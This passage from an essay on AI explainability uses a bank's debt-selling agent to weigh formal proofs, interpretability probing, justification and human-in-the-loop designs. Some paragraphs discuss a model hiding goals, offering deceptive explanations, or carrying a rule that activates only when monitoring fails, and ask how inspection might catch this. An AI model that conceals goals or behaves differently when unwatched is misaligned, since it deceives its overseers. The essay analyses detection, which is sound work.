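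Williams replies that understanding a system is different from verifying a claim about it. A computer-checked proof that the agent never sells a debt because of a complaint would reassure the managers even if nobody could follow the proof. But they would first have to define "because of a complaint" precisely enough to prove something about it, which is the last difficulty the commenter raised.

### Inspecting the model's internals

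Researchers with access to a neural network's weights can study how it works without trying every input. As the network processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers. Researchers look for patterns in these lists that correspond to a concept, then strengthen or suppress a pattern and observe how the output changes. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, cites work by Anthropic that isolated parts of a network responsible for particular behaviour. Changing those parts changes the output, but not always as intended, because the parts interact in many ways.

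In the bank's case, examiners might find a pattern that appears when the agent reads a complaint. If suppressing that pattern makes the agent keep a debt it would otherwise have sold, the complaint influenced the sale, whatever reasons the agent gave. This check doesn't rely on the agent's own account, so people could compare the agent's explanation with it, as they can compare a written credit narrative with attributions.

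Kim and colleagues think that inspection of this kind may suit safety-critical uses, such as searching for hidden goals, better than conversation. They also suggest combining the two by questioning a model while altering its internals, which they compare to surgeons talking to a patient during brain surgery. A deceptive model would then have to reconcile its explanation with evidence it doesn't control. They report no experiment that tests this proposal.

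Inspection also has gaps. A researcher who labels a pattern "complaint" has written another simplified explanation, and the pattern may also respond to rudeness or legal language. Failing to find a suspicious pattern doesn't prove there isn't one. Inspection could distinguish P from Q if Q's extra rule left a trace during ordinary cases, but the mechanism behind it might stay inactive until the monitoring fails. Examiners could try to trigger it by simulating a failure, if they thought of that possibility.

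### If explanations can't keep up

Sarkar doubts that explanations will ever catch up with the growth of models. Any explanation short of the full list of parameters and internal values leaves something out. Because readers can absorb only a limited amount, explanations can't grow along with models and have to omit more as models get larger.

A short explanation of a complex system can still be a good one. Human brains are very complex, but "my bus was cancelled" can fully explain why someone was late. A simplified explanation is adequate if the parts it omits don't affect the answer to the question. Most of the model may be irrelevant to the borrower who asks why the agent sold her debt, but the omitted parts may include exactly what the managers are worried about.

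Sarkar thinks losing the race would be less serious than it seems. Most technology does mundane, low-stakes work, and people rarely want an explanation of a film recommendation. A model can also be wrong but useful, like Earth-centred astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions well. For riskier uses, people could choose simpler models, build in concepts that users understand, pass laws or give users more control. This argument is reasonable for film recommendations, but Sarkar also expects the same general models to serve both trivial and dangerous purposes, so the low stakes of most uses offer little reassurance about the dangerous ones.

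Another option is to justify decisions instead of explaining them. *Justifiability and AI* (2026) distinguishes the reasons that moved a decision-maker from the reasons that support the decision, and argues that people can trust a model they can't explain if good reasons support its decisions. The bank might show that selling a particular debt was sensible, regardless of how the agent chose it. That could settle whether the sale was prudent, but it wouldn't reveal that the agent picked this debt from a hundred equally suitable ones because the borrower had complained.

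Buijsman argues that leaving out explanations also leads to worse results. In important decisions, a person usually acts on the system's output, and may do so badly. Accuracy, which defenders of opaque systems often say is what matters, is therefore not enough. In one study he cites, people trying to spot deceptive hotel reviews were right 55.5% of the time without AI and 53.9% with advice from a system that was 86% accurate, because they mostly kept their first answer when the system disagreed. In another, 181 recruiters did worse with an 85% accurate system than with a 75% accurate one, because those with the better system made less effort.

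These studies show that an accurate system doesn't guarantee good decisions, but they don't show that explanations would help. Buijsman acknowledges that standard explanations, such as lists of important features, have brought little or no improvement. He infers that these methods fail to make systems understandable, not that understanding is useless. A few studies offer some support, finding that explanations designed to make a particular answer easy to check reduced overreliance. But the inference makes his claim hard to refute, because any explanation that doesn't help can count as one that failed to make the system understandable.

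His practical proposal depends less on this evidence. He recommends using opaque AI in roles where a person can explain the final decision without referring to the AI. One AI system used in hospitals suggests tests that would reduce uncertainty about whether a patient has sepsis, and doctors then make the diagnosis from test results they understand. At one health insurer, a model approves straightforward claims, and staff decide all the others without seeing the model's advice. Similarly, a lender could let a model approve loans but leave every refusal to a loan officer, who would then have to give the applicant the officer's own reasons.

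The bank could apply this by letting its agent draft letters and propose repayment plans while employees decide which debts to sell. The bank would lose some of the savings that made the agent attractive, since employees would have to examine those accounts themselves. The agent would still influence the decisions, because its letters and plans help determine which borrowers fall further behind.
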